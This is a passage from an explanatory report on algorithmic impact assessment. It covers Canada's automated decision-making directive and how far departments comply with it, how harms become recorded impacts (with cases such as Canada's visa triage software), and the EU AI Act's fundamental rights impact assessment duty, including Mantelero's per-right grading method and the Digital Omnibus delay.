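The table omits recourse because it does not depend on the level. Even at Level I, departments must tell clients how they can challenge a decision. The Treasury Board amended the directive again in June 2025, with the stated aims of making systems more transparent, holding senior officials more accountable and improving testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American risk guidance to Canadian rules. Under the 2026 guidance, the requirements for peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

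The biggest step is from Level II to Level III, and in the worked example one mitigation point separates them. At Level II the welfare office could let its software decide a case without anyone looking at it, but at Level III a person has to decide and the head of the department has to approve the system.

A human decision-maker may offer less protection than the table suggests. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as objective or neutral. The requirement will also be harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an institution using agents under the directive needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to them.

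Approval at Level III is also a fairly weak check, because it comes from the department's own head. A department needs outside permission only at Level IV, where it must go to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Treasury Board is the closest thing in the scheme to an accountability forum, but few departments are likely to need its approval, because a system must score at least 76% to reach Level IV.

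### When departments complete and publish the form

A department completes the form at the start of the design phase, so the result can guide consultation and planning. It completes the form again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes this second version in English and French on the government's open-data website. Privacy officials should review this version before publication. The department must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage, before it develops or buys anything.

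Peer review has to fit between the two versions of the form. The 2025 guide suggests allowing one to three months for it, at a point when reviewers can see something close to the real system and the department still has time to fix the problems they find. Reviewers should have technical or ethical expertise and at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work. The department chooses them, but the guide recommends people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work as a mutual favour.

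After launch, departments must update the assessment on a schedule they set and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are rated Level III or IV.

### How many systems the duty reaches

Departments have been slow to publish their assessments. Bitar and colleagues found only five on the government's website in 2022, three years after the directive took effect. There were 18 in April 2024. That August, the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, counted 22, nearly half of which covered immigration systems (*AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024).

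The number has grown since. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists a November 2024 assessment of the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, a June 2025 assessment of inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers, and an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition in the passport programme. If departments withdrew none of the earlier assessments, the total had reached at least 25.

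The number of automated tools is far larger. In April 2024 a register compiled by researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 of them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 4% of these tools, or about 12, had a public assessment. Some of the 18 published assessments presumably covered tools missing from the register. In November 2025 the government released its own AI register, with 409 systems in 42 organisations.

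Many of the 409 systems do not need an assessment, so 25 out of 409, or about 6%, is not a fair measure of how often departments comply. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system needs an assessment only if it meets five conditions.

The first condition is that the directive must cover the institution using the system. It covers about 97 federal institutions, but legislation exempts some, including the Canada Revenue Agency, and the armed forces fall outside the legal definition of a department. The revenue agency therefore does not have to assess its software for detecting fraudulent transactions, even though the software is on the AI register. National security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

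The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only if the department has significantly changed them since. Routine maintenance does not count as a significant change, but using an old system on a new group of clients does.

The system must also contribute to an administrative decision, one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. This excludes email filters and tools that summarise news articles, but includes a system that summarises a claimant's file for an officer, even though the officer decides the claim. The guide also lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent among its examples of activities in scope.

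The software also has to replace or assist human judgement. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations set that minimum age is exempt, as are programs that automate calculations. The exclusion is understandable but a little worrying, since a wrong calculation can harm a claimant as much as a wrong judgement.

The last condition is that the system is in production, meaning that its outputs affect real clients, even if only in a pilot. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the systems on the government's register were still in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production.

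They also found that about 86% of the systems were for government employees. Those systems can still be in scope, because an employee may use one to decide what happens to somebody else, as would be the case with the welfare office's fraud software. Nobody can calculate how many departments are failing to publish a required assessment until somebody checks each entry against all five conditions.

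Das and colleagues report that few entries on the register had a completed assessment, and they see a gap between what the government formally requires and what the public can see. More broadly, they criticise the entries for describing what software can do and how much time it should save, but seldom how staff learn to use it, how they check its output or how it might fail. One border agency system, SSAName3, draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but the register has almost nothing on how officers review or interpret those flags. Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear under that name.

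Some of these gaps may come from how the government made the register. It assembled this first version from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests, and has promised an improved one. Das and colleagues studied the entries but did not observe the offices that use the systems, so they cannot tell whether staff lack training or the government just did not mention their training. Either way, a traveller cannot use the register to find out what happened.

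### Repairs, and the case for keeping the form

Bitar and colleagues wrote the third review in 2022 as members of the Secretariat's data and AI team, though it represents their position, not the government's. They attributed the small number of assessments partly to the exemption for older systems and partly to the pandemic, which had drawn staff away. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive or which systems it covered.

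They found gaps in the rules too. The directive did not protect federal employees, although the government had used automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. Departments did not have to publish peer reviews, and the rules were so unclear about when to publish an assessment that a department could wait until well after launch. The rules also required a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining one. The consequences for breaking them ranged from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive.

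The Secretariat had to review the directive every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to complete. The small team in charge was almost always reviewing the rules, which left it less time to help departments follow them.

The government fixed several of these problems in April 2023. It extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review's findings before launch, and added questions on the reasons for automating. Canada's Chief Information Officer presented the changes in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as a way to reinforce transparency and accountability. The government also changed the interval between reviews to two years.

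That record is part of the case for the design. Departments within the directive's scope must complete the form whether or not there has been a scandal. The form also costs less than a typical environmental assessment, since it requires no fieldwork or outside consultants. Peer review, training and human decision-makers cost more, but most of that spending is for systems with higher scores.

A department can also repeat the assessment whenever its system changes, using the same questions and weights. Scores are harder to compare over longer periods because the tool itself has changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 50% on that version may not be equivalent to 50% today.

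Publication may be the assessment's most valuable feature. Anyone can read a department's answers, check the points and ask why a system that stops people's payments has a low impact score. The Secretariat also publishes the scoring rules, so outsiders can discover that a department could skip consultation and still earn the 15% deduction. A similar bias in a consultant's written judgement would be much harder to find and harder to correct. The Secretariat, by contrast, could stop treating unknown risks as low by changing one sentence in its instructions.

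## What counts as an impact

If a system harms people in a way that none of the 65 risk questions in Canada's questionnaire covers, the harm adds nothing to the score, even if the department answers every question truthfully. Someone therefore has to decide which effects belong in an assessment before anyone can score them. That decision is easy to overlook, partly because people often use "harm", "risk", "impact" and "rights violation" interchangeably.

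Suppose a welfare office's fraud software wrongly flags a claimant, and the office stops her payments for six weeks. She falls behind on her rent and has to borrow from her sister. These consequences are the harm. Before the office started using the software, there was a risk of this harm, which depended on its likelihood and severity. The impact is whatever the office's assessment records about the harm, perhaps the expected number of payments stopped in error, or a tick beside "moderate effect on income". A rights violation occurs if the office denies her something the law entitles her to, such as notice before her payments stop.

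A claimant with savings might get through the six-week suspension comfortably even though the office broke the law by giving no notice. Another might lose her flat although the office followed every rule. Violations and hardship can occur separately, so an assessor who looks for only one will miss cases of the other.

Some definitions of harm include rights violations. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and counts the breach of a right as one kind. This definition suits lawyers looking for gaps in legislation. Assessors do better to keep rights violations separate from harms, because obeying the law can correct a violation, while hardship that the law allows may require a change in the rules.

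### Stand-ins for harm

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that assessors construct impacts. A harm happens whether or not anybody assesses it, but it becomes an impact only when the people involved in an assessment agree on how to categorise it, how to measure it and who must answer for the result. Until then the harm is real but unrecorded, like a claimant's unpaid rent when the office has no column for it.

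Environmental assessors also use stand-ins for harm. They estimate how much more of a pollutant a river will contain if a project goes ahead. People living nearby care more about whether their children will become ill or struggle at school. Connecting the measurement to those harms takes a chemist who knows how the pollutant moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how it affects children's learning. Even a well-established measure can be wrong. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

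Facebook's consultants in Myanmar recorded, as an impact on the right to security, that accounts spreading hate speech or inciting violence might not be "identified and removed". The entry fairly described a moderation problem that Facebook could fix, and the company did remove pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, under pressure from both the public and the assessment. But a Rohingya family that had fled to Bangladesh would hardly recognise the entry as a description of what had happened to them.

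Software can have the same problem built in. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a scoring tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether somebody will report the child again if the county does not investigate, and whether the county will place the child in foster care if it does. Virginia Eubanks, whose criticism Metcalf and colleagues summarise, pointed out that these outcomes record how neighbours and officials behaved, not whether abuse occurred. If officials have been too quick to remove children from poor families, the tool can learn to predict that they will do so again, and its predictions will look accurate. An assessor who used accuracy as the measure of impact would then count repeating the officials' mistakes as good performance.

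Assessors are most likely to record harms they already have tools to measure. Researchers have developed many ways to check whether a model treats demographic groups differently. In the United States, they have concentrated on the groups protected by employment discrimination law, partly because companies want to limit their liability. No comparable measures exist for a claimant's dread of opening official letters. Watkins and colleagues call the definition of an impact an ethical choice because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'.

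Every measurement leaves something out and can still be useful, but omissions matter more in an impact assessment because the organisation choosing the categories may face consequences for what they reveal. Metcalf and colleagues argue from history and a few well-chosen cases, so they cannot say how often assessments miss serious harms. They still want assessors to use stand-ins, but ones as close to the harm as possible. The welfare office, for example, could count wrong flags and also telephone a sample of the wrongly flagged claimants to ask about rent arrears.

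### Individuals, groups and society

The size of an effect also depends on whether the assessor looks at one person, a group or a whole society. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit each year, and the new software comes with an online form that takes six minutes longer than the old one. No claimant would sue over six minutes, but together they lose 10,000 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

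The software also speeds up most decisions, so 99,000 claimants get their money two days earlier, while the 1,000 it flags wait 60 days longer. That is 198,000 days saved and 60,000 lost, so the average claimant gets paid about 1.4 days sooner. The office could truthfully announce faster payments on average without mentioning that 1,000 people waited two extra months.

If most of those 1,000 people were recent immigrants, the office would also need to record the effect on them as a group. Smuha calls this collective harm, the sum of similar harms to the members of a group. The 10,000 lost hours are also a sum of individual losses. Smuha defines societal harm as damage to an interest that everybody shares, including people who never encounter the system. For example, caseworkers with a large backlog might start accepting every score without checking it. Nobody would then take real responsibility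 for whether the decisions were lawful, which would weaken the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit.

Individuals are poorly placed to complain about societal harm. They may not know that a system affected them, may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, or may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service. This practical problem remains even if, as a sceptic could argue, societal harm must be a large number of small or delayed harms to individuals, since a society consists of individuals.

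Societal harm also tends to build up slowly, as many organisations do similar things. This seriously limits impact assessment, because an assessor studying one welfare office's software may find almost nothing wrong even when the combined effect of fifty offices is considerable. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, identifies a similar gap in EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm and leave out the cumulative effects of lawful systems. Smuha suggests a public body to monitor such effects, much as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than pollution, but existing indices break it down into parts that researchers can compare between countries.

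### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used software since 2018 to sort applications for visitor visas. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the software identifies routine applications and automatically approves the applicants' eligibility. These include some applications from people whom Canada has approved in the past ten years. An officer then checks for security problems and criminal records and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. The department found that it could assess the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster with the software.

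According to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, the department published its Algorithmic Impact Assessment in January 2022, with a result of Level II. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software only sorted applications, automated only favourable findings and followed immigration law. The form was mostly multiple choice and left little room to elaborate.

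*Is This Not Enough?* compares this assessment with what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers read the assessment and an accompanying peer review by Canada's National Research Council for material on office procedures, officers' discretion and the model. In September 2025, they also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigrating to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, which produced 42 clusters. They closely read the three clusters that were specifically about visitor visas, which together contained about 5% of the posts.

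They describe three mismatches, or "asymmetries", between the official account and the applicants' experience. The epistemic asymmetry concerns who understands the decisions. The peer reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency, but applicants could not see its rules and tried to work out from one another's refusals what the department wanted. One person wrote that the department had refused a friend a transit visa, partly because of insufficient funds. The friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours, and the writer asked whether this was not enough.

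Jurisdictional asymmetry means that the same rules can affect people differently depending on their nationality and where they apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with family, and how large a bank balance to show. Another person asked whether having an American visa would speed things up. The assessment mentions bias testing in relation to gender but contains little about nationality or wealth, although IRCC says it reviews the rules for discriminatory effects. The department first used the software on applications from China and India, where volumes were high, so nationality determined who encountered it first.

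The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting and its effects on families. Applicants reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Some were waiting to attend weddings or take up jobs. One woman, due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her. The department had already refused the family's visa applications, and she feared that another refusal would harm their chances later. "Little to no impact" would not accurately describe the process for her.

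The applicants' complaints on Reddit do not show that the department gave the software the wrong rating. They were about the visa process as a whole and rarely mentioned the algorithm. Officers, not the software, issued the refusals, and the delays may have come from staffing, security checks or the number of applications. People who have had trouble are also probably more likely to post. The researchers could not recover deleted posts, and they do not present the posts they collected as representative of public opinion.

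The department and the applicants also made different comparisons. An assessor has to compare using the software with having officers sort the applications themselves. The pregnant woman compared her experience with getting a prompt, understandable answer. The software may have made little difference to her case, or even shortened her wait, although the process still harmed her considerably.

Even so, the researchers identify an effect that the assessment should have covered. The software helps routine applicants most, while people with complicated applications may wait as long as before. As with the welfare payments, a faster average could hide long delays for a minority. The software could also lengthen some people's waits if the department moved officers from complex applications to the growing pile of pre-approved ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the department could probably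 find out. Since it introduced the software for China and India first, it could compare how waiting times for complex applications changed there with how they changed in countries where officers were still sorting everything themselves.

This kind of delay is easy to miss under the federal directive, which covers only systems that contribute to an administrative decision. Putting an application in a slow queue does not count as one, however much the applicant loses by waiting. The department therefore did not have to assess the tools that sort applications for study permits or those from seasonal farm workers returning from Mexico, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. It did assess the sorting of visitor visa applications, because that was part of a system that also approves eligibility.

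### Keeping the list manageable

A department could reasonably object that adding every neglected harm would make assessments unmanageably long. If the form lists waiting as a harm, somebody will propose adding anxiety, then the cost of an immigration lawyer and the effect on Canada's reputation abroad. Officials with 200 categories may spend only a few seconds on each, and could give the serious harms less attention than they would with a short list.

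Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which they call the "assessor's regress". An office can check whether its assessment found all the harms only by doing another assessment, which is open to the same doubt. They think the process can end only in a legitimate accountability forum, where regulators, companies, independent researchers and affected communities agree that the list of harms is wide enough. Such an agreement would give officials a defensible point at which to stop, though it would not prove that the list was complete.

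They also argue that a regulator should not settle the list of impacts alone, because it lacks the technical access and contact with communities to do so. That requirement is too strict if it means waiting for everyone to agree. A regulator can publish a minimum list now and add to it when people report harms it left out.

Scenario writing is one way to find those omissions before a system causes damage. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in EU countries to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harmed the news environment. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 information technology workers. They kept 119 stories after removing those that were off-topic or that they suspected a chatbot had written. They sorted the harms in these stories into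 themes without starting from an official list.

Writers in all three groups described job losses, inaccurate news and difficulty telling fact from fiction. Only news consumers wrote about damage to mental health and weariness with the media, only content creators about journalism becoming hard to distinguish from advertising, and only technology workers about hacking. News consumers were also the only group to raise copyright, although content creators presumably had more to lose.

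These differences are a good reason to ask more than one group, but the experiment probably exaggerates them. The researchers told each group to write about a main character from that group, so technology workers wrote about technology workers. Each group also produced only 35 to 43 usable stories, so one person's idea could make a theme look specific to that group. The writers varied in occupation but not much else, as 106 of the 119 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree.

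The method is fairly cheap for what it produces. Paying 156 writers £11 each cost about £1,700 before small bonuses, although reading and sorting the stories took much more work. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024), the same researchers accept that large studies can be costly, that the instructions can bias the stories and that the results do not provide standard measurements. They doubt that companies will adopt the method widely unless policymakers require it.

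A scenario can show that a harm is plausible but not how likely it is, so an assessor still has to estimate the risk. More stories also make the list of harms longer, so the assessor could reasonably stop collecting them when several in a row add no new kind of harm, provided the writers are varied enough. For visa triage, a few stories each from applicants, officers and immigration lawyers would very likely have mentioned missed weddings and births.

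Asking a language model to write the stories would save money, but it may not uncover new harms. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a prompt that told the model which type of impact to write about. That was reasonable for studying how people judge the effects of regulation, but an assessor using the same prompt would get vivid examples of harms already on the list and would have no reason to expect new ones.

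Standard criteria address the problem by limiting how much assessors can leave out. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) proposes criteria under five headings: the legal and ethical basis, the rules of the process, the method, the engagement of affected people and the oversight of the assessment. The criteria are drawn from earlier work on privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments. They are for judging how an organisation carries out an assessment and do not prescribe a list of impacts, because the researchers do not think a single assessment can suit every use of AI. An organisation could therefore follow a respectable process and still overlook the people stuck in a slow queue.

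Züger, State and Winter (*Impact Matters!*, 2026) designed an audit for AI projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. Once a project is in use, outside auditors interview the people involved and rate its social, environmental and economic impacts against a catalogue of criteria. The auditors can then ask what has happened rather than predict it, but the audit comes too late to protect the first people affected.

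These methods would work better together. A short compulsory list would make assessments comparable, and scenarios written before launch could suggest additions to it. Interviews after launch could show which of the predicted harms had happened. The assessor should also publish the effects it considered but left out, with reasons, so that an applicant or a journalist can challenge specific omissions. The visa form needs only a small addition covering how the system changes waiting times, both on average and for the tenth of applicants who wait longest.

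## Assessing effects on rights: the European duty

An immigration department that measures its waiting times still has to decide how long is too long. If it considers only the overall benefit, it can accept very long waits for a few people in return for shorter ones for everyone else. Legal rights restrict such trade-offs. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, equal treatment and access to a court, among other rights. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a system may affect those rights before they use it. This is called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

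### What changes when the yardstick is a right

A few Charter rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions. Governments can limit most of the others, but only under the conditions in Article 52. The limit must have a basis in law and leave the core of the right intact. It must also be necessary, and proportionate to a recognised public aim or to the protection of other people's rights.

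Suppose the welfare office with the fraud software is in an EU country and wants to stop payments as soon as a claimant gets a high score. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim. To show that stopping payments is necessary, the office would have to explain why it could not keep paying while an investigator checks the claim and later recover the money from anyone who had cheated. Even if the office showed this, the measure could be disproportionate because it saved little money and left hundreds of honest people unable to pay their rent.

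Other people's convenience carries little weight in assessing effects on rights. If the law entitles the 1,000 flagged claimants in the earlier example to a hearing before their payments stop, the office cannot skip the hearings just to pay everyone else sooner. It can weigh one right against another, or against a serious public interest, but it must justify the decision to the people who lose out.

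Article 47 of the Charter also guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law are violated. An assessor who expects some wrongful suspensions therefore has to find out who can reverse one, how long that takes, and whether the claimant will learn that software was involved.

### Which deployers must assess

Article 27 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. These include uses in biometrics, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* places the duty on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and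 health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are listed as high-risk but exempt from this duty.

The welfare office would therefore probably have to make an assessment, and so would a private bank that buys credit-scoring software. A private company that screens job applicants with AI would not have to, although recruitment is on the high-risk list. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the assessment as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems, which seems to overstate the duty's reach, since ordinary private employers are exempt. The duty also does not cover every cloud contract, data-centre investment or partnership between AI companies, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, so it will reveal little about who controls the technology.

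The act's "filter" also lets a developer take a system in one of the listed areas out of the high-risk category by concluding that it does not pose a significant risk. This relieves the developer's customers of the assessment too. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants regulators to apply the filter narrowly and watch how developers use it.

### The six elements

Article 27 lists six things a deployer must describe. The table shows what a hypothetical bank might write about software that scores consumer loan applications.

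| What the deployer describes | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software scores every online application. A low score means refusal unless a loan officer intervenes. |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Daily for three years, on about 40,000 applications a year |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially young people and recent arrivals in the country, who have short credit histories |
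| The specific risks of harm to them | Refusing people who would have repaid, who may then borrow at a higher rate or go without a car they need for work |
| Human oversight, following the developer's instructions | Trained loan officers review borderline scores and can overrule them |
| What it will do if the harm happens, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the software, and refused applicants can ask for a review |

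Although the assessment is named for rights, its risk element is about harm. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that an Article 27 assessment therefore covers the impact on rights only indirectly. The bank could thoroughly describe how a refusal harms people without ever asking whether refusing so many recent arrivals amounts to unlawful discrimination.

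The list also omits necessity, so a deployer can complete all six elements without explaining why it needs the system or whether something less intrusive would work. This is a strange gap in an assessment of rights. The list does not require the deployer to consult anybody either. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that Recital 96, in the act's explanatory preamble, only suggests involving stakeholders.

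### When to do it, and whom to tell

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it can rely on its own earlier assessment or on one the developer has already made. This saves work, but a developer's assessment will not cover how this bank handles complaints.

During use, the deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. The duty therefore depends on the deployer noticing the change. If the bank's loan officers gradually stopped overruling low scores, human oversight would have changed considerably, but the bank might not notice because nobody had decided to change anything. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends a firmer routine, in which organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints for as long as the system is in use, and update the assessment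 after any material change in the model, its provider or the setting.

The deployer then sends its results, on an official template, to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has urgently authorised a system for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 itself does not require the bank to wait for a reply or to publish anything. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024) also points out that there is no specific fine for ignoring the duty.

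### Why a data protection assessment is not enough

Many of these deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where that assessment meets part of Article 27, the new one complements it, so the deployer need not repeat the work. The GDPR also requires an assessment of whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, a question Article 27 leaves out, so a bank that carries out both assessments should still consider it.

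In Catalonia, data protection officers can use a single form for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* begins with a shared description of the project, including whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. It then covers data protection and fundamental rights in separate parts.

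Assessors are supposed to also consider other rights in a data protection assessment, but in practice they tend to neglect them. According to European Commission advice quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, assessors justify their decisions in data protection categories, which hides their reasoning about everything else. The bank could collect its data lawfully, store it securely and keep it accurate, and still refuse a disproportionate number of recent arrivals.

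FRA (2025) found a similar weakness when it interviewed AI developers, vendors and users. Existing assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights. Awareness of these risks had increased somewhat since the agency's work in 2020 but was still limited. The interviews covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits, according to Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*.

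### Grading each right separately

Article 27 requires a description of risks but gives no method for judging how serious they are. The most developed method comes from Mantelero, who led the group that wrote the Catalan model and then adapted the approach for scientists seeking EU research funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) contains this later version, prepared for the Commission's research ethics team. It is advisory and carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act.

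An assessor first identifies the rights that the system could affect, and then takes them one at a time:

1. Grade the probability of harm, and the exposure, meaning how much of the affected population it could reach. Together these give the likelihood.
2. Grade the gravity of the harm, and the effort people would need to overcome it. Together these give the severity.
3. Combine likelihood and severity into an overall risk for that right.
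4. Choose measures to reduce the risk, then repeat the grading to find the residual risk, which is what remains.

Every grade is low, medium, high or very high, and the assessor combines grades using four-by-four grids. Mantelero does not add the grades into a total or allow a low risk to one right to compensate for a high risk to another.

Suppose the bank tests its scoring software on old loans that customers repaid in full. The software would have refused 16% of the recent arrivals among these customers and 4% of the others. The bank also worries that the account statements it analyses could reveal an applicant's illness or religion, and that some applicants might misunderstand the loan offer. In this simplified example, the bank combines two grades by taking the level midway between them and rounding up, instead of using Mantelero's grids.

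| Right | Probability and exposure | Likelihood | Gravity and effort | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High, high | High | High, medium | High | High |
| Data protection | Low, medium | Medium | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium |
| Consumer protection | Low, low | Low | Low, low | Low | Low |

If the bank averaged its high, medium and low results, it could report a medium risk. Its clear loan offers would then help to hide its refusals of recent arrivals. Canada's questionnaire adds up the points for different effects, so it also lets good results offset bad ones. With separate grades, the bank has to deal with the high risk of discrimination however well it scores elsewhere.

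The bank still has some influence over the result because it chooses the population in which to measure exposure. Suppose 2,000 of its 40,000 applicants are recent arrivals, most of whom have the short credit history that the software marks down. Exposure is high among recent arrivals but low among all applicants. Using all applicants would reduce the likelihood to medium, and the overall risk would remain high only because this bank rounds up. Since Article 27 requires deployers to identify the groups likely to be affected, measuring exposure within each group seems the more sensible reading.

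To reduce the risk, the bank accepts records of rent and utility payments as evidence that someone pays on time. Every applicant refused because of a short credit history will also get a free review by a loan officer within a week. In a new test, refusals of recent arrivals who would have repaid fall from 16% to 6%. Probability and exposure both drop to medium. Gravity stays high because a refusal is as serious as before, but the effort needed to overcome a refusal drops to low. Likelihood and severity are now both medium, and so is the residual risk.

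Even with a medium grade, the remaining gap is lawful only if the bank can justify refusing recent arrivals more often and show that no other workable way of judging them would turn away fewer reliable borrowers. Mantelero provides for a separate balancing test where rights and other protected interests conflict.

The method is already in use outside research. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software that takes organisations through the Catalan version (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Users enter the same four ratings for each right, and the software recalculates the risk after mitigation. An APDCAT official said in 2025 that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference. According to APDCAT, the working group has tested the model in five real use cases, which shows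 that organisations can complete the assessment but not that it protects people.

### HUDERIA and FRAIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA, short for an impact assessment of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its scope is broader than that of Article 27. Assessors first examine a system's context to decide how much further study it needs. They then involve stakeholders, assess the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. HUDERIA would be a better starting point than a bank's loan-by-loan analysis for studying whether automated decisions are weakening public institutions.

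The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), developed by researchers at Utrecht University, is mainly a guide to a discussion among officials, lawyers and technical staff. They discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and techniques it would use, and how staff would act on its output. They then work through the effects on rights, including how serious the interference would be, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim and whether a less intrusive option exists. A welfare office could decide during that discussion, before grading any risks, to keep paying claimants during investigations.

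Mantelero's 2024 paper criticises early versions of HUDERIA (a 2021 proposal) and FRAIA (a 2022 text), and some of those criticisms may no longer apply. It also argues more generally that questionnaires are limited as a way of assessing risk. Mantelero's own method uses a questionnaire for planning and scope, and matrices to grade the risks. The Dutch approach seems better suited to deciding whether to use a system at all, while graded risks make it easier to check whether a safeguard has made any difference.

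### The Digital Omnibus and the draft template

Deployers were supposed to begin making these assessments on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). They became law in July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

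The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The delay covers Article 27, which is in Section 3. For systems in the Annex III areas, the new date is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

The official template is also unfinished. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the act, published a draft on 16 November 2026, with a notice explaining which deployers must do an assessment and when. The draft's questions follow the six elements, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission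 also plans to offer as an online tool.

Supporters of the delay argue that much of what organisations needed to comply with the act was not in place. According to the recitals in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, late national arrangements led to a burden that was "heavier than expected", and the changes simplify the act while preserving the level of protection. White & Case notes that many of the technical standards and guidelines were also unfinished. Banks, which will have to assess their credit scoring, were among those that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

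In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective, but worried about how the delay would affect fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly. They wanted lawmakers to keep the original timetable or, failing that, to keep the delay as short as possible (DLA Piper, *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards*, 2026). In November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

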